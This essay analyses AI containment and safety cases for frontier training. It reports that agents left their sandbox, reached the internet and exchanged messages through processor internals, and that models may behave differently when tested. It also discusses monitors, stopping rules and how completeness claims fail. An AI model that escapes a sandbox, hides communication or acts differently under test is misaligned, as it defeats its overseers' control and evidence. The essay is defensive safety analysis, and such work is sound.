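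Independent layers reduce the harm from an omission nobody noticed. If a second layer stops 99 of every 100 escapes, the 50 expected hits in 1,000 runs fall to 0.5. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident is some evidence that monitoring can work as such a layer. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox.

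When estimating how much damage an escaped agent could do, an operator should use the measured shutdown time rather than the target. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, the alert came in time, but the shutdown took far longer than 30 minutes.

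### What could still defeat the argument

Every permitted service has its own unknown flaws. OpenAI's testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of the services the company had deliberately kept. Lu and colleagues face the same problem because their guarantee assumes that the hardware and software enforcing the rules have no vulnerabilities. They acknowledge that no hardware or software meets this standard in practice, and they try to keep the part that must be trusted small.

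One reason given for preferring an isolation layer called gVisor to standard Docker containers is that researchers had reported one known vulnerability in such layers over ten years and 37 in Docker. The smaller number could reflect better design or less searching. A team of capable agents might quickly find more vulnerabilities in these layers.

Layers can also share a cause of failure that nobody included in the diagram. For example, two virtual machines can have separate firewalls, accounts and settings but run on the same chip. Lu and colleagues exclude attacks on the processor's internal workings, as is normal in software security, but OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through those workings.

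Testers may also have the same blind spots as the model they are standing in for. OpenAI expects models to soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. If one company's models confine the agent, test the boundary and monitor the result, a route past the boundary that none of them considers will not appear in any of their reports. Such a route does no harm while the confined model misses it too, but a later model could notice it, or an agent could learn of it from something it reads.

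Some evidence suggests that the source of the tests matters. Zabolotnii evaluated a strict rule for coding agents, under which an action goes ahead only if it passes every mandatory check. When another vendor's model wrote new test cases without seeing the earlier ones, the rule let through 35 of the 79 planted failures, or 44%. As Zabolotnii notes, no decision rule can use a check that nobody has built. The cases were artificial, so 44% is not an estimate for real systems, but the result is a good reason to include searchers from more than one developer.

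### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after the name-resolution incident. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions.) The paper's guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

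To test containment, OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox, the infrastructure behind it and every service the model could touch. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the attackers should include checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, and that the testing should be repeated. A checkpoint is likely to share more of the contained model's skills than an unrelated tester would. Repetition matters because the checkpoint may still be weaker than the model the same run produces a week later, so each test supports a claim only about the next stretch of training.

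The guidelines also call for a monitor that can pause a run automatically, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and thresholds that block progress if models increasingly recognise tests. The thresholds matter because, if a model behaves differently when tested, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave later. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a case that follows them doesn't cover the model's use inside the company or by customers.

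*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the operating practices. They include written dissents describing how the run might fail, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, the ability to pause and roll back, and a section on the completeness of the remaining risks. The only comment thezvi makes on that section is "I continue to worry about the enumeration pattern". The worry is presumably that readers can mistake a list of known risks for a list of all risks.

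He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This is probably the most useful addition anyone could make, because OpenAI would then have a record of both a and e, and could tell whether a quiet month was due to the model or the boundary.

OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This caveat is well founded, because the set of hazards isn't fixed. Nuclear risk analysis had flaws too, and the reviewers of the reactor safety study WASH-1400 were certain that its error bands were too narrow. But nuclear analysts could collect years of event reports from plants that stayed roughly the same, while a developer who changes the model every few weeks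 has to restart much of that record each time.

OpenAI's practice also seems narrower than its proposal. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that the company writes explicit safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs "we expect to significantly increase capability". OpenAI therefore has to predict which runs those are, and a run that increases capability more than expected could start without a safety case.

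Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. He adds that a rule that blocks only dangerous deployments may act too late and doesn't address other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research.

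His first objection is strong against a claim that the model itself is safe, but weaker against a claim that a particular sandbox will contain a particular model for eight hours, because people can test that. The point about pressure applies to both claims, and Mylius's analysis describes the same danger in a hypothetical case where developers delay a shutdown for competitive reasons. A number written down in advance is harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "adequate safeguards", although a company determined to proceed can also change the number.

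### Containment testing as a stopping rule

OpenAI's search in late September was meant to help it decide whether to resume training. The testing teams had clear objectives: internet access, boundary crossing and contact between isolated agents. There was also a standard for the boundary. As quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the company must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". OpenAI described the tests in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, an October post published three weeks after training resumed.

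It is much less clear what would have counted as failure. The agents achieved all three objectives at least in part, though their internet access was limited. Under a failure-free rule, any one of these successes would have ended the test, but OpenAI fixed what it found and resumed testing. If the word "arbitrary" excludes limited access, the results may never have breached the standard. But OpenAI published the wording after it knew the results, so an outsider can't tell whether it had decided on that exception beforehand.

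Press accounts of the tests also don't give a required number of runs, a confidence level, or a rule for how much retesting should follow a repair. These omissions matter because the repaired system may have had almost no test record of its own. The September search was very useful for finding problems, but the public evidence doesn't show that it provided a rule for when to stop testing. The decision to resume seems to have been a judgement, which is reasonable if the people who made it describe it that way.

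OpenAI could turn the same tests into a stopping rule with few additions. Before the first run, it would record which models will attack, for how long and with what information, and would count any unapproved connection as a failure, however limited. Training would resume only after a stated number of runs without a failure since the last repair. Testing might take a long time, and it should continue as long as agents keep finding routes.

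OpenAI now tests its containment continuously and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Continuous testing needs a rule for when a discovery should stop training, but not one for when to stop looking. A sensible minimum would be to stop training when testing finds any route that monitoring failed to detect.

### The claim that survives

The strongest completeness claim that an operator can defend for a capable agent concerns a specific search in a specific configuration, together with a limit on harm. For the sandbox, it might read:

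> In the configuration of 1 December, a team of ten agents, with the source code and eight hours to search, gets data to an unapproved host in fewer than 1% of runs, with 99% confidence. The sandbox holds nothing confidential. If an agent gets out, the system cuts its connection within ten minutes, and the agent can destroy at most ten hours' work.

Supporting the first sentence would take 459 clean runs since the last repair, or about 37,000 agent-hours, using the strongest available models from at least two developers on tasks that the agents can't finish within the rules. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about ten times as many runs, so few operators will do many more than 459.

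A bound of 1% still allows up to ten escapes in 1,000 such runs. The rest of the claim makes this tolerable, and it also holds up best when the model changes. An operator who removes confidential data from the sandbox doesn't have to predict how a stronger model will search in order to limit what it can steal. But the time limit needs its own evidence, because an escaped agent could damage other people's systems within that time.

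The claim depends on several conditions:

- The contained agents are no better at finding routes than the testing team, and no more than ten of them can share finds.
- Each run lasts no longer than the test did.
- The permitted services behave as they did during the test.
- The mechanism that cuts the connection doesn't share a cause of failure with the boundary.
- The monitoring during the test would have detected every escape.

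The first condition is the most likely to fail unnoticed. The operator can check it by planting ten known weaknesses in a copy of the sandbox and having both the testing team and the new model look for them. If the model finds one that the team missed, the condition has failed and the claim no longer holds. If the model finds none that the team missed, that is weaker evidence that the condition holds, because the planted weaknesses may not resemble the real ones.

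The coverage claim should lapse when the model changes, even to a later checkpoint from the same training run, and stay lapsed until the operator has repeated the tests. The same should apply after a new service, a longer time limit, a larger group of agents, a new kind of task or any successful escape. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, and a sandbox's context includes the model inside it. A fixed expiry period, perhaps 30 days, would cover changes that nobody reports.

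The industry has begun to discuss what should trigger such a renewal. According to a Greek report of 1 December, OpenAI has proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. It would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity alone would therefore be a poor trigger for renewing a containment claim, because a model could become much better at searching while its score stayed the same.

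The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If the operator renews a coverage claim only when a model is ready for release, the claim would have stopped being valid during training without anyone noticing.
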